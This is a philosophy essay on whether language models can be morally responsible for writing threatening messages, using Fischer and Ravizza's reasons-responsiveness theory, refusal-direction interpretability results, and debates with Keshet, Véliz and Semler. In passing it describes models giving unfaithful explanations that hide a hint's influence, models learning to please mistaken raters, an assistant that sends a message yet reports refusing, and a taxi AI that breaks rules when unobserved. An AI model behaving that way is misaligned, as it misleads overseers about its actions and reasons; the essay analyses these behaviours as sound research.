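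Pattison and colleagues conclude that refusal is decoupled from the models' capacity to reason about whether a rule is legitimate. That is probably right for many of the replies, but a model can discuss a reason without finding it sufficient. It might accept that a housing policy would be unjust if the user's account were true, but refuse because it doubts the account. That model would be responding to reasons, even if it gave them the wrong weight. Researchers could test this by giving the model independent proof of the user's account. If the refusal rate didn't fall, doubt about the account would not explain the refusals.

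### Refusing because of the reason

Weak reactivity requires the agent to do otherwise because of the reason it recognised. Models often give reasons for what they do. For example, a model might refuse to write messages for a user and explain that they would terrify the user's former partner. The explanation is faithful if it describes what actually led to the refusal.

We can't assume that a language model acts on the reasons it recognises. A common test is to add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. Models often switch to B and justify it with reasoning that never mentions the hint. Similarly, a model could refuse a request because it contains the word "frighten" but give the former partner's fear as its reason, since good explanations of refusals usually include reasons of that kind.

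People also give mistaken explanations of their own actions. A manager may turn down an applicant because of his accent and sincerely believe it was because of his references. Fischer and Ravizza's clause concerns what produced the action, so a mistaken explanation doesn't by itself show that the agent failed to react to a reason. A model that gives no explanation could still have refused because of the harm. When an explanation is unfaithful, we have to find the cause some other way.

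Researchers can do that at three stages. They can change the request while keeping its alarming words, as described earlier. They can edit the written reasoning, for instance by deleting the sentence about the former partner's fear, and let the model continue from there. If the model refuses just as often without that sentence, the sentence probably had little effect on the refusals. They can also alter the hidden states, as Zhao and colleagues did.

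Their results with Llama 3 show that the harmfulness direction can cause refusals, because adding it to harmless requests made the model refuse. This is the closest thing in their study to a refusal because of recognised harm, but it doesn't show that Llama 3 usually refuses because of harm. For that, we would want to know whether subtracting the direction from ordinary harmful requests makes the model stop refusing them. When the researchers subtracted it, they instead measured how the model answered questions about harm.

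When researchers make a model refuse by adding the refusal direction, they intervene in the process that produces its answer, much as Black's device would have pushed Jones towards Gore. Nothing about the request explains the refusal. These refusals therefore don't count towards weak reactivity, even though researchers can produce them in almost any of these models.

The clause also requires the agent to carry out its choice, which matters when a model can use tools. Suppose an assistant with access to the user's email receives our request. It might send the first message, then write that the messages would terrify the former partner and that it won't send them. Anyone who read only the final reply would record a refusal. To test whether such a model reacts to reasons, researchers have to check what it sent.

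### Mele's objection to weak reactivity

Current chat models very probably meet the weak reactivity condition, since a single refusal for a recognised reason is enough, even one like Model B's over cookery. Because the condition is so easy to meet, we should ask whether it measures the kind of control that responsibility needs.

Alfred Mele argued that weak reactivity to reasons isn't enough for moral responsibility. His example is Fred, an agoraphobe who missed his daughter's wedding. Fred would have gone out if the house had been on fire, so he counts as weakly reactive even on the day of the wedding. Mele points out that we can usually imagine some such reason even in extreme cases of phobia and addiction, in which case requiring weak reactivity would exclude almost nobody.

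Part of Fischer and Ravizza's answer is that Fred is responsible for staying at home but not necessarily to blame for it. They defend this by comparing him with two other people, one who has an urge that really is irresistible and one who stays inside because someone is stimulating his brain. Fred's fear is strong, but his case differs from both, and they want a theory that marks the difference. They add that one could describe the difference in other terms.

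We could say that Fred, unlike the marionette, has some control over whether he goes out, and then ask whether he has enough to be responsible. Their reply assumes that the line between responsible and not responsible must fall between Fred and the marionette, but Fred might not be responsible either.

Fischer later wrote that he wasn't sure what to say about Fred, and that a largely successful theory may still give uncomfortable results in marginal cases. He was willing to accept Mele's suggestion of a stronger reactivity condition. An agent's responses would then fall into "spheres of responsiveness", and responses in the outer spheres, such as fleeing a fire, might not count. He admitted that the borders could be hard to locate, but thought the change would leave the rest of his theory intact.

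Others have proposed a stronger condition. McKenna suggests requiring reactivity that is strong enough to escape the objections but weaker than receptivity, though he credits Mele with the point that it would be hard to say how much weaker. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* argues that responsibility requires much more responsiveness than Fischer and Ravizza's view does. But requiring people to react to most of the reasons they recognise would start to excuse the weak-willed shoplifter, as strong responsiveness did.

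Consider an invented model, F, that recognises the reason to refuse in each of these cases:

| What the user wants | How often model F refuses |
|---|---|
| To annoy a former partner | 1 per cent |
| To frighten a former partner | 2 per cent |
| To drive a witness into hiding | 4 per cent |
| To poison a city's water supply | 97 per cent |

Suppose that model F never refuses the matching harmless requests. On the original theory, its refusal over the water supply is enough to make it weakly reactive when it writes the frightening messages. With spheres, that refusal is comparable to the raging fire, so we would look instead at reasons about as strong as the one model F failed to act on, and it hardly ever acts on those. The stronger condition therefore seems to fit model F better, although we would still have to choose a threshold for enough control somewhere between 2 and 97 per cent.

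### Is reactivity all of a piece in a model?

Gary Watson objects to the claim that connects the fire with the wedding. He worries that Fischer and Ravizza explain an agent's abilities through counterincentives, the rewards or threats that would get the agent to act differently. An agent's ability to act differently when he faces a large enough counterincentive doesn't obviously show that he could do so without it. Someone who lifts a car off a trapped child may be unable to lift it on an ordinary afternoon, however good his reason.

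Fischer and Ravizza can reply that reactivity is all of a piece, so that if Fred can react to the fire, he can react to the wedding. But whether that follows is the point in dispute, and their reply to Mele restates the claim without adding an argument for it. Fischer has since called it "not entirely uncontentious". He concedes that reacting may still be very difficult on a particular occasion, which makes the claim easier to accept but less useful. If Fred "can" go to the wedding even though he has been unable to face leaving the house for ten years, we may doubt that this sense of "can" is the one that matters for responsibility.

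It is hard to see how anyone could settle the dispute for people, because we can't examine the capacity to recognise a reason separately from the capacity to act on it. Zhao and colleagues' results begin to make this possible for a model, and some of them support Fischer and Ravizza. The harmfulness directions varied much more between kinds of risk than the refusal directions did. For hate, harassment and violence, the refusal direction had an average similarity of 0.89 to those for other risks, compared with 0.6 for the harmfulness direction. This looks like Fischer and Ravizza's view that the power to recognise reasons is uneven but the power to act on them is general.

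A further hint comes from other researchers' finding that training a model to accept unsafe requests in one area may make it behave unsafely in others too. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this may happen because the areas share a representation of refusal. If each kind of reason produced refusals in its own way, we would expect the unsafe behaviour to be more confined to the area of training.

But a shared refusal direction shows only that refusals share their last step. If a building has many smoke detectors and one alarm bell, and smoke in the kitchen sets off the bell, we know that the bell works but not that the detector in the cellar is connected to it. Similarly, model F may have a working way of refusing, which it uses to protect the water supply, that is barely connected to the fear of a former partner. Watson's objection would then be right about model F, even though all its refusals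 end in the same step.

The steering experiments suggest that the link between recognising harm and refusing is stronger in some models than in others. If adding the harmfulness direction reliably produces refusals, the link is strong, as it seems to be in Llama 3. It seems weaker in Llama 2 and Qwen 2. The authors speculate that the harmfulness signal alone may sometimes not be enough for a refusal. This evidence is indirect, because adding a direction to a hidden state is not the same as giving a model a reason, and the same addition may disturb one model more than another.

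A better test would strengthen the model's representation of one kind of harm at a time, first threats, then fraud, then secret tracking, and record how often the model refused each time. Its reactivity would be all of a piece, at least for harms, if every kind of harm it represents could produce refusals, but not if threats did and secret tracking never did. The test would also have to include reasons unrelated to harm. All the refusals behind the similarity of 0.89 were of harmful requests, so they don't show whether Model B follows its cookery rule using the capacity it would need to refuse to terrify a child.

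Until someone has run such tests, we shouldn't infer from a model's refusal of one thing that it could have refused another, though often we don't need that inference. McKenna notes Ishtiyaque Haji's proposal to keep the reason the same and vary the agent's background beliefs. For Fred, we would ask whether he would have gone to the wedding if he had believed that the streets would be empty. For the model that wrote the frightening messages, we can keep the former partner's fear in every request and vary the rest of the conversation. If the model refuses in a fair share of those runs, but not when the fear is absent, it can react to the reason that it ignored. If it never refuses in those runs, its refusals over cookery or the water supply are poor evidence that it could have refused to write the messages.

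## Does responding to reasons take understanding or consciousness?

Suppose a model passes every test in the last two sections. It recognises reasons to refuse in an understandable pattern, and it refuses to write the frightening messages because of the former partner's fear. A critic could accept these results and still deny that the model responds to reasons. The critic would say that it responds to patterns in text that usually go along with reasons, but doesn't understand why anyone's fear matters.

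Some critics think that a model can't recognise anything as a reason because its states mean nothing to it. Others think that understanding moral reasons requires being able to feel pleasure and pain.

### Keshet's argument from meaning

Keshet makes the case about meaning in four premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent can be morally responsible only if it can make commitments.
2. To make commitments, an agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to take its actions as its own.
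3. An agent with these capacities has the kind of free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models have neither capacity.
5. Language models are therefore not fit subjects of moral responsibility.

To support premise 1, Keshet contrasts a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. The deceiver has committed herself to a course of action, and others can ask her to answer for it. Keshet cites Fischer and Ravizza as sharing this view, but their conditions don't mention commitment. The weak-willed shoplifter meets the responsiveness condition even though he thinks he shouldn't steal. Keshet allows that a commitment may be "defective", which would let him count the shoplifter as committed, but then almost anything people do on purpose involves a commitment.

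Premise 2 relies on intentionality, the philosophical term for the way a thought is about something. If you look into a yard and think there is a dog in it, your thought is about a dog, and you are mistaken if there isn't one. Keshet calls this intentionality intrinsic because the thought has meaning for you, whereas a thermometer's reading means nothing to the thermometer. He thinks commitments need intrinsic intentionality. Someone who intends to keep a promise understands what she has committed to do, so she can later recognise whether she has kept or broken the promise.

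The conclusion follows from premises 1, 2 and 4, so the argument doesn't need premise 3. Keshet uses premise 3 to explain why sampling isn't choosing. On his account, freedom consists in acting for reasons and owning one's actions. A random draw adds neither, though it might supply freedom if freedom were just unpredictability.

Fischer would agree that chance doesn't give an agent control. But this is only an objection to the view that models choose because their outputs vary. The process that sets the probabilities is a better candidate for a choice. Suppose the user's wish to frighten someone raises the probability of a refusal from 0.1 to 0.97. That process explains why the model refuses for almost any random number the software draws.

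Most of the dispute is therefore about premise 4. Keshet defends it partly by arguing that learning to predict the next token teaches a model regularities in how people use words, but not what the words mean. He also says that sampling plays no part in training. This is true of the first stage but not of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores of replies it has sampled. A chat model's tendency to refuse threats comes from later training, so regularities in ordinary human writing can't fully explain it. Keshet could answer that people set the scores, so any standard in the model still comes from them. But children also learn which acts are wrong from other people's approval, and we don't conclude that the word "wrong" means nothing to them.

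Keshet also appeals to two older arguments. In 1980, John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce good answers without understanding a word. Searle concluded that following rules for manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. Critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand. Keshet relies on Searle's conclusion but doesn't discuss this exchange.

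Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could get their meaning if a system can define them only by other symbols. Such a system would be like someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Keshet thinks text-only models are in this position. He adds that images and sound help only a little, because models that take them in still rely heavily on text and often describe things that aren't there. These errors suggest that current models connect words to the world poorly, but they don't show that such a model could never connect them well.

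### Keshet's reply to compatibilists

A compatibilist could object that, to be free, an action only has to come from a mechanism that responds to reasons. Keshet says that his account is compatible with this, and that models fail the compatibilist's test anyway. In his view, models don't evaluate reasons, recognise them as reasons or endorse what they produce, because statistical correlations govern their behaviour.

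This is the part of his argument that matters most for Fischer and Ravizza's theory, but he asserts it without asking what a model would do if the reasons were different, which is what their conditions are about. He contrasts statistical correlation with control by reasons, but a single process could involve both. A complete description of Jones's neurons wouldn't mention the candidates' policies, even though Jones deliberated about the election. Likewise, knowing that a model computes probabilities doesn't tell us whether its refusals respond to reasons.

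It is also unclear what Keshet means by recognising reasons as reasons. If he means treating a fact as counting for or against an action, researchers can test for that, and the evidence from hidden states suggests that some models register harm and use the information. If he means that the fact must have meaning for the model, no behavioural test could show it. His reply then depends entirely on premise 4 and gives a compatibilist who rejects that premise no new reason to change her mind.

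Keshet comes closest to a test when he discusses promises. A model might say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking one in another, without being able to reconcile the two answers. A lawyer can also argue both sides of a question, so the contradiction alone proves little. A stronger test would be to show the model both answers and ask which one it stands by. Keshet is confident that the model couldn't settle on either, but he doesn't describe trying this.

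### How a functionalist would answer

Functionalists hold that a state counts as a belief or a desire because of its role, including what causes it and what it causes. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, also sets out the standard theory of action, on which people act intentionally when their beliefs, desires and intentions cause their actions in the right way. If someone picks up the phone because she wants to chat and believes a friend is calling, that desire and belief make up her reason.

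A functionalist can say that a model refuses to write the frightening messages for a reason if one of its states functions as a belief that the former partner would be afraid, another functions as a desire to avoid this, and the two together produce the refusal. The belief-like state would also have to lead the model to say, if asked, that the former partner might have trouble sleeping, and to drop its objection if the recipient turned out to be an actor who had asked for the messages.

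This is a stricter test than producing the right outputs. One model might refuse requests because of states like these, while another refuses the same requests after checking each one against an enormous list of forbidden sentences. Keshet overlooks this difference in his reply to functionalism. He correctly describes functionalism as a theory about causal roles, but then argues that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't give a system's states any meaning. He adds that functional organisation isn't enough without intrinsic meaning, which only restates his own view.

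Functionalists have their own difficulty, because their view may imply that a thermostat acts for reasons. A thermostat has a state that varies with the temperature and a setting that works as a target, and together they turn on the heating. If that is enough for acting for a reason, so many things do it that it can't help us decide what is morally responsible. Functionalists can require that belief-like states combine with many others in flexible ways, which rules out the thermostat. But it is hard to say how much flexibility to require, and a language model's flexibility falls somewhere between a thermostat's and a person's.

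### Two claims that models have free will

In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) looked for these capacities in four models. Porter gave each one a series of decisions about a self-driving car that would either kill two pedestrians or go over a cliff and kill its passenger. The model rated both outcomes from −100 (extremely undesirable) to +100 (extremely desirable) and chose one. Porter then told it that the passenger was its mother, increased the number of pedestrians until it chose to sacrifice her, and added friends who pleaded with it. All four models sacrificed an ordinary passenger to save two pedestrians, but spared the passenger when she was their mother.

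| Model | Rating for killing two pedestrians, ordinary passenger | The same, mother as passenger | Pedestrians needed before it sacrificed its mother | The same, with friends pleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −90 | −30 | 8 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −80 | +20 | 20 | 500 |
| o1-preview | −90 | −70 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus | −80 | −90 | 5 | 30 |

Porter counts these changes as evidence that the models respond to reasons and have key features of free will as compatibilists understand it. Some of the changes make sense. More deaths are a stronger reason to turn the car, and every model eventually chose to turn it as the number of deaths rose. But the deaths of the same two pedestrians shouldn't become less bad because someone else is in the car, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings imply that their deaths became desirable. The model may have been rating the whole decision instead of the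 deaths, but that wouldn't explain why it needed 500 pedestrians instead of 20 once some friends had pleaded with it. Fischer and Ravizza's interviewer would have trouble finding an understandable pattern in these answers.

The hypothesis was also very easy to confirm, because Porter would have counted it as false only if the models' decisions had never changed. A change for a bad reason therefore supported it as much as a change for a good one. Porter included no irrelevant changes to the scenario for comparison, such as a different colour of car. And since language models have no mothers, they may have been judging what a person should do.

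Finally, Porter asked the models to look for inconsistencies in their decisions and to describe any cognitive dissonance they had experienced. All four found inconsistencies. Porter concludes that they experienced dissonance, which the paper defines as a kind of psychological discomfort, but a model can write about discomfort without having any. GPT-4 and o1-preview also proposed to revise their principles, which is more interesting because Keshet doubts that a model could reconcile its conflicting answers. The experiment ended there, so we don't know whether their later decisions would have followed the new principles.

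The philosopher Frank Martela reaches a similar conclusion by argument alone. According to Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, his 2025 paper discusses Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to play Minecraft, and Spitenik, a hypothetical assassin drone. He argues that we can explain their behavior only by supposing that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He calls this functional free will and doesn't claim that it involves consciousness.

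Martela builds on Christian List's theory of free will. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) proposes that we ask only whether we have good explanatory reasons to see a system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives and control what it does. Keshet objects that such explanations are useful for prediction but don't show that the system really has beliefs or commitments. List and Martela can reply that we have no better way of finding out whether anything has goals, since we also attribute goals to other people to explain what they do.

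Even if they are right, functional free will is much less than Fischer and Ravizza require. We can explain a chess program's moves by supposing that it wants to win and chooses among the legal moves, but it recognises no moral reasons. The same may be true of the drone. Martela himself says that free will isn't sufficient for moral responsibility and that an AI has no moral compass unless someone gives it one.

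### Véliz's moral zombies

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that an algorithm can't be a moral agent unless it is sentient, by which she means able to feel pleasure and pain. Her title comes from the philosophy of mind, where a zombie is an imaginary being physically identical to a person but without conscious experience. A moral zombie would give to charity or betray its friends without ever feeling compassion or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms are partly like this, since they make some of the decisions that people make but don't feel anything.

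Suppose you ask a moral zombie to stop stepping on your foot because it hurts, and it stops. Véliz doubts that it has responded to your reason, since it has never felt pain. Similarly, if a robot offered to carry someone's heavy shopping, she thinks the person's aching arms would be part of an instruction to the robot, not a reason for it. In her view, a reason has to matter to the agent, and nothing can matter to a being without feelings. An agent can change course in response to a reason only if it can "*feel* the pull of reason".

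Véliz was writing about spam filters, chess programs and software that selects job applicants, and some of what she says about them isn't true of language models. She says we can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. But Lazar got Claude to help him by answering its concerns, without changing its code. She also points out that programmers can only give a machine stand-ins for moral reasons. If they tell it not to make people cry, they have to add an exception for vaccinating children, and they will never think of every exception. Developers don't teach language models with lists of rules and exceptions, but a rater's score is also a stand-in for what is right, and a model may learn to please the raters when they are wrong.

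Her main claim, that a being without feelings can't value anything and so can't act for moral reasons, doesn't depend on these details. She supports it with Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a passion or desire. But that supports her conclusion only if desires have to be felt. Semler notes that the most popular modern version of Hume's view defines a desire by how it combines with beliefs to produce action. For example, a teacher who wants a marker to write on the whiteboard may reach for one without feeling any desire for it.

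### Semler's reply

Semler asks whether we could in principle build a robot that is a moral agent but has no phenomenal consciousness, meaning there is nothing it is like to be the robot. It would still need access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, memory and other mental work. She doesn't claim that any existing system is a moral agent.

She divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three capacities. Suppose Aleks can walk home by a short route, on which he would injure a bystander, or by a longer one on which nobody would get hurt.

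- He is sensitive to moral considerations if he picks out the injury as morally relevant.
- He recognises a moral reason as a reason if he counts the injury against taking the short route.
- He has regulative control if he can decide accordingly, and would decide differently if the reasons were different.

Semler thinks that a being without feelings could have all three. It could learn about an injury from a description, or identify pain from brain activity. When comparing the two routes, it could count the injury against the shorter one and therefore choose the longer one. Feelings help people do this quickly, but she says Véliz mistakes the usual way of doing it for the only way. People sometimes follow an argument without feeling its force, or do the right thing even though their feelings pull them the other way. If we learned that someone had made a series of good moral decisions without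 being influenced by feelings, we wouldn't conclude that the person had ignored the reasons.

Semler and Fischer use "regulative control" differently. Fischer means real access to alternatives, which Jones lacks. Semler means something closer to what Fischer and Ravizza call reactivity, and the deliberation that produced Jones's vote has it. Semler's other two capacities roughly correspond to receptivity.

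Véliz can fall back on the more modest claim that we need some experience of pleasure and pain to sympathise with others. She accepts that we can sympathise with kinds of pain we have never had, as someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

Semler replies that our own experience often contributes little to our moral understanding. Mel can't learn what depression is like from ordinary sadness, and someone with depression might reasonably object if she claimed she could. We have no idea what suffering is like for an octopus, but we understand that it is wrong to make one suffer. People can also understand why it matters that someone is a refugee without having been refugees themselves.

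Everyone in these examples is conscious, as Semler admits. The examples show that we don't need any particular experience to understand a moral reason, but not that we could understand one without any experience at all. Similarly, a child can learn to read without any particular book but still needs something to read. There are no clear cases of moral understanding without consciousness. Even corporations, which some philosophers regard as responsible agents without a consciousness of their own, have conscious members.

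Semler therefore says she has at least shifted the burden of proof to those who think consciousness is necessary. That seems fair for sensitivity and control, which we can describe entirely in terms of information and decisions. It is less clear for recognising a reason as a reason, because Véliz and Semler disagree about what that involves. If a moral reason is a consideration that counts for or against an action, a being without feelings could recognise one. But if it must also matter to the agent, we first need to know whether anything can matter to such a being.

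Fischer and Ravizza don't mention feelings in their own conditions for moral responsibility. Mele asked them whether a community of emotionless beings, like Spock in *Star Trek*, could include morally responsible agents. They answered that it depends on what moral responsibility is. In their book, they tie it to attitudes such as resentment, but they aren't certain of this view. They also describe a "ledger" view, on which a responsible agent is someone whose conduct others can fittingly judge as right or wrong. On either view, the agent must see itself as a fit target for those attitudes or judgements. An emotionless being might meet this requirement on the ledger view if it really had beliefs about itself. Keshet denies that language models really have such beliefs.

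### Testing for moral understanding

A person might follow a moral rulebook, giving each reason the weight the book assigns it, without understanding any of it. Semler accepts that a moral agent needs more than this, and uses six abilities that the philosopher Alison Hills listed in 2009 as necessary for understanding why something is so. In the running case, the fact to explain is that writing the messages would be wrong, and the explanation is that they would frighten the former partner. The table pairs each ability with a possible test for a language model.

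| Ability | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong | Offer the real explanation and a bad one, such as that the messages are too long, and see which the model accepts |
| Explain in your own words why it is wrong | Ask the model to explain it to a child |
| Conclude from the explanation that it is wrong | Describe the fear that the messages would cause, without calling anything wrong, and ask whether to write them |
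| Draw a similar conclusion in a similar case | Describe what it would be like to have someone secretly follow your car, and ask whether to help a user do this |
| Give the explanation when told that it is wrong | Tell the model that writing the messages is wrong and ask why |
| Give the explanation in a similar case | Tell the model that secretly tracking someone is wrong and ask why |

Capable models could probably give a good explanation of why the messages are wrong, since they can already write good criteria for analysing moral cases. But their training data contains many explanations of why threats are wrong, so they could be repeating one. The similar cases are a better test, especially if they are unlike anything in the training data. A model that recognised threats but had never learned that secret tracking is harmful might still work this out from its understanding of fear. If it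 couldn't, we would have reason to doubt that it understood what was wrong with the threats.

Requiring these abilities may be too strict a standard for people. Paulina Sliwa objects that accounts of this sort confuse understanding something with being able to put it into words. Someone may know that a remark was cruel and be unable to say why. A language model is more likely to be able to explain why the remark was cruel without understanding it, so researchers should also run these tests inside ordinary requests.

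Semler points out that none of the six abilities requires feeling. Hills treats them only as necessary for understanding, so someone could still say that a model with all six doesn't understand why threats are wrong. But they would have to explain what the model lacks and why that lack would stop it from responding to the reason.

### Psychopaths and language models

Critics often compare language models to psychopaths, who can state moral reasons without being moved by them. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Sinnott-Armstrong explains that psychopaths can say that murder and assault are wrong, but profoundly lack empathy, guilt and remorse. Many are also impulsive, but he thinks the main question is whether they are receptive to moral reasons. They may know the rules without appreciating what is wrong with breaking them.

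To test this, Sinnott-Armstrong and his collaborators gave prisoners a task that measures automatic reactions to words such as "murder". The reactions take less than a second, so people can't easily control or fake them. Prisoners with low scores for psychopathy had the expected negative reaction to words for moral wrongs. Those with high scores showed little or no such reaction, although they reacted normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that the high scorers can state moral rules but don't make moral judgements the way other people do.

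Véliz thinks psychopaths show that a being can be intelligent without being a moral agent. Psychopaths can feel pain, so sentience isn't enough for moral agency, but she thinks it is necessary for the moral emotions they lack. She also cites evidence that psychopaths who can tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. Semler suggests that psychopaths may simply be bad moral agents, who understand moral reasons but don't act on them. Their trouble may instead come from wider problems in governing their own behaviour. If either explanation is right, psychopaths don't show that an agent has to share other people's pain to understand why causing it is wrong.

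Language models and psychopaths can both talk fluently about morality, and we have reason not to take either's talk at face value. But a psychopath may say that assault is wrong and then commit assault, often to get something he wants, whereas a chat model usually says that threats are wrong and then refuses to write them. We doubt the psychopath's understanding partly because of how he behaves, but we may doubt the model's even when it behaves well.

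Sinnott-Armstrong's test also doesn't work for models. In a person, an automatic reaction to the word "murder" is some evidence of a moral attitude, because the reaction is hard to fake. A language model associates "murder" with negative words because they often appear together in its training data. A model that had never learned to refuse anything would have the same association, so it would pass the test even though it would help with any request.

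On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, guidance control requires recognising some moral reasons, so psychopaths who can't recognise any lack guidance control over their crimes. *Responsibility status of the psychopath* describes two camps. One holds that the general ability to reason about what to do is enough for responsibility, while the other also requires a grasp of moral reasons. Fischer and Ravizza belong to the second. Baxter (2017) argues more narrowly that psychopaths aren't responsible for failing to act on the kinds of reasons they can't respond to, which leaves open whether they are responsible for ignoring other kinds.

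A psychopath who recognises moral reasons but never acts on them is a harder case. If he would stop for a large enough fine, he seems to meet the conditions for moderate reasons-responsiveness, because the reason he reacts to doesn't have to be moral. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* argues that Fischer and Ravizza's attempts to deal with such problems rely on internalism, a family of views that tie reasons to what can motivate the agent. On one such view, recognising a moral reason always moves the agent at least a little, so a psychopath who is never moved by moral reasons hasn't recognised them. The paper objects that Fischer and Ravizza can't rely on internalism, because they want their theory to stay neutral about the nature of reasons.

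Model B, which helped to terrify a child but refused to break a rule about cookery, raises the same problem, since we assumed that it recognised eight moral reasons. If this kind of internalism is true, the model must do more than answer moral questions correctly to show that it recognises those reasons. They must also make it at least slightly more likely to refuse. Model B complied every time despite them, so researchers would have to look at the probabilities of its possible replies before the software picked a token. If the child's fear made no difference to those probabilities, model B would fail for lack of receptivity, and on Fischer and Ravizza's account it would never have had guidance control over what it wrote.

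## Would a reasons-responsive model be culpable?

Passing Fischer and Ravizza's whole test for moderate reasons-responsiveness would not show that the model in our case deserves blame, even if it recognised the former partner's fear as a reason to refuse, could have refused because of it, and wrote the frightening messages anyway. Coates and Swenson, who build on the theory, treat responsiveness as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, and even a responsible agent may not be blameworthy.

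### From responsibility to blame

The largest gap is ownership, which would require the model to see itself as a fair target of resentment, based on suitable evidence. Children get such evidence when their parents scold them for what they did on purpose and excuse accidents. A chat model has processed many descriptions of people blaming each other, but developers also train it in how to talk about itself. They could train the same model to say that it takes full responsibility for its replies or that it is only software, so either statement would be weak evidence of what the model believes about itself, if it believes anything.

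The evidence is also a problem because there is no settled practice of blaming models, whereas a child joins a practice of blame that already includes people like her. Whether models are fair targets of blame is the question we are trying to answer. So a model's chance of meeting the ownership condition may depend partly on how people come to treat models.

Blame also requires knowledge, and a receptive agent may still not know the facts in a particular case. A nurse who would never knowingly inject poison may inject it from a mislabelled bottle. A user could ask a model for a list of things that frighten people who live alone, then start a new conversation and ask for short notes from an anonymous admirer. Neither instance of the model has enough information to recognize the plan to frighten someone.

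But ignorance isn't always an excuse. We would blame the nurse if she had noticed the broken seal and hadn't checked. A model that finds a real street address in a supposed stage thriller and doesn't ask about it is in a similar position. Coates and Swenson suggest that agents can meet the knowledge condition to different degrees. If so, a model with some grounds for suspicion would have only a partial excuse. In our case the user states the aim, so the model doesn't have the excuse of not having been told.

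Finally, the act must be wrong. Complying with a harmful request is the wrong output by definition, but a model is culpable only if it broke a requirement that applied to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "responsibility" sometimes means obligation, as in the claim that one country has a responsibility to help another. A critic could say that the company is obligated to prevent threats and the model is not. But this is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the model passed the test. If the former partner's fear is a sufficient moral reason for the model not to write the messages, then presumably the model ought not to write them.

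An agent can meet all these conditions and still have an excuse, as Fred may for missing the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza think an agent is either responsible or not, while blameworthiness comes in degrees.

### Blaming a model for what it doesn't care about

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, instead base blame on what an agent cares about. Suppose Abegail steps on your foot because someone pushed her, and Babila steps on it because she wants to hurt you. Your foot hurts equally in both cases, but only Babila's act expresses something bad about her. It is fitting to think her cruel and to disapprove of what she did, a response they call attributability blame. It doesn't include resentment or imply that anyone deserves punishment.

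Their main example is a taxi driver, Travis, who cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. He can't drive around him, stopping would cost time, and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi whose main goal on the road is also to maximise profit. It has learned that breaking traffic rules pays when nobody is watching, and in the same lane it does the same thing. They argue that Tesber is blameworthy as follows:

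1. An agent is blameworthy, in the attributability sense, if it lacks an intrinsic desire for something right or good and this lack explains what it did. (An intrinsic desire doesn't depend on a more basic one.)
2. AI systems such as Tesber can have intrinsic desires.
3. Tesber has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people.
4. This lack explains why Tesber ran the man over.
5. Tesber is therefore blameworthy for running him over.

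Premise 1 simplifies a principle from the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. Their principle also covers agents who positively desire something bad. To support premise 2, Altehenger and colleagues consider four theories of desire. On one, a desire is a disposition to do whatever seems likely to bring about a certain outcome. On another, it is a state whose function is to cause such actions, and designers can give a state that function. Tesber has desires on both of these theories. On a third, a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure, and Altehenger and colleagues say only that nobody can yet rule out such dispositions in AI systems.

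Arpaly and Schroeder hold the remaining theory, that to desire something is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward. When Ella smiles at Louis as they dance, his brain strengthens the connection that produced his last step, and his desire for people to smile at him consists in his brain responding to smiles this way. Tesber could have a learning system like this, but a language model fits the theory less well. The scores it learns from usually come from outside it, and in an ordinary chat service its weights no longer change when a user asks for frightening messages. This theory makes it doubtful that such a model has any intrinsic desires, while the first theory makes it much more plausible that it does.

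Premise 4 relies on the view that an absence explains an outcome only if there are nearby possible worlds in which the missing thing is present and makes a difference. Crops can fail because the rains didn't come, since rain might easily have come and saved them. But it would be wrong to say that they failed because aliens didn't grant eternal life to every creature on Earth, even though that would also have saved them. Altehenger and colleagues argue that designers could easily have given Tesber a desire to avoid killing people, or Tesber could have learned it. A toddler or a dog could not easily have had such a sophisticated desire, so the argument doesn't imply that toddlers and dogs are blameworthy.

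I would put the most pressure here, because the premise makes an agent's blameworthiness depend on what other people could have done.

 

Imagine two identical self-driving taxis, each of which runs over a man. The first taxi's company has finished an update that would make it care about pedestrians but hasn't installed it. The second taxi's company has no idea how to make such an update. If a taxi's blameworthiness depends on whether it cares about pedestrians in some nearby possible world, only the first taxi is blameworthy, even though the two are the same inside. The difference seems to lie in the companies.

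Altehenger and colleagues could give up the requirement and accept that toddlers and dogs are blameworthy too. They say this would be less troubling than it sounds, because attributability blame doesn't justify punishment. But the more easily this kind of blame applies to dogs, the less it resembles what we ordinarily mean by culpability.

Their account does handle sampling well. If a model refuses the request for frightening messages in 970 of 1,000 runs, and this user happened to get one of the other 30 replies, indifference doesn't explain the messages. The model is more like Abegail, and the random draw is like the push. If the model complies in nearly every run, its lack of concern for the former partner explains the messages much better.

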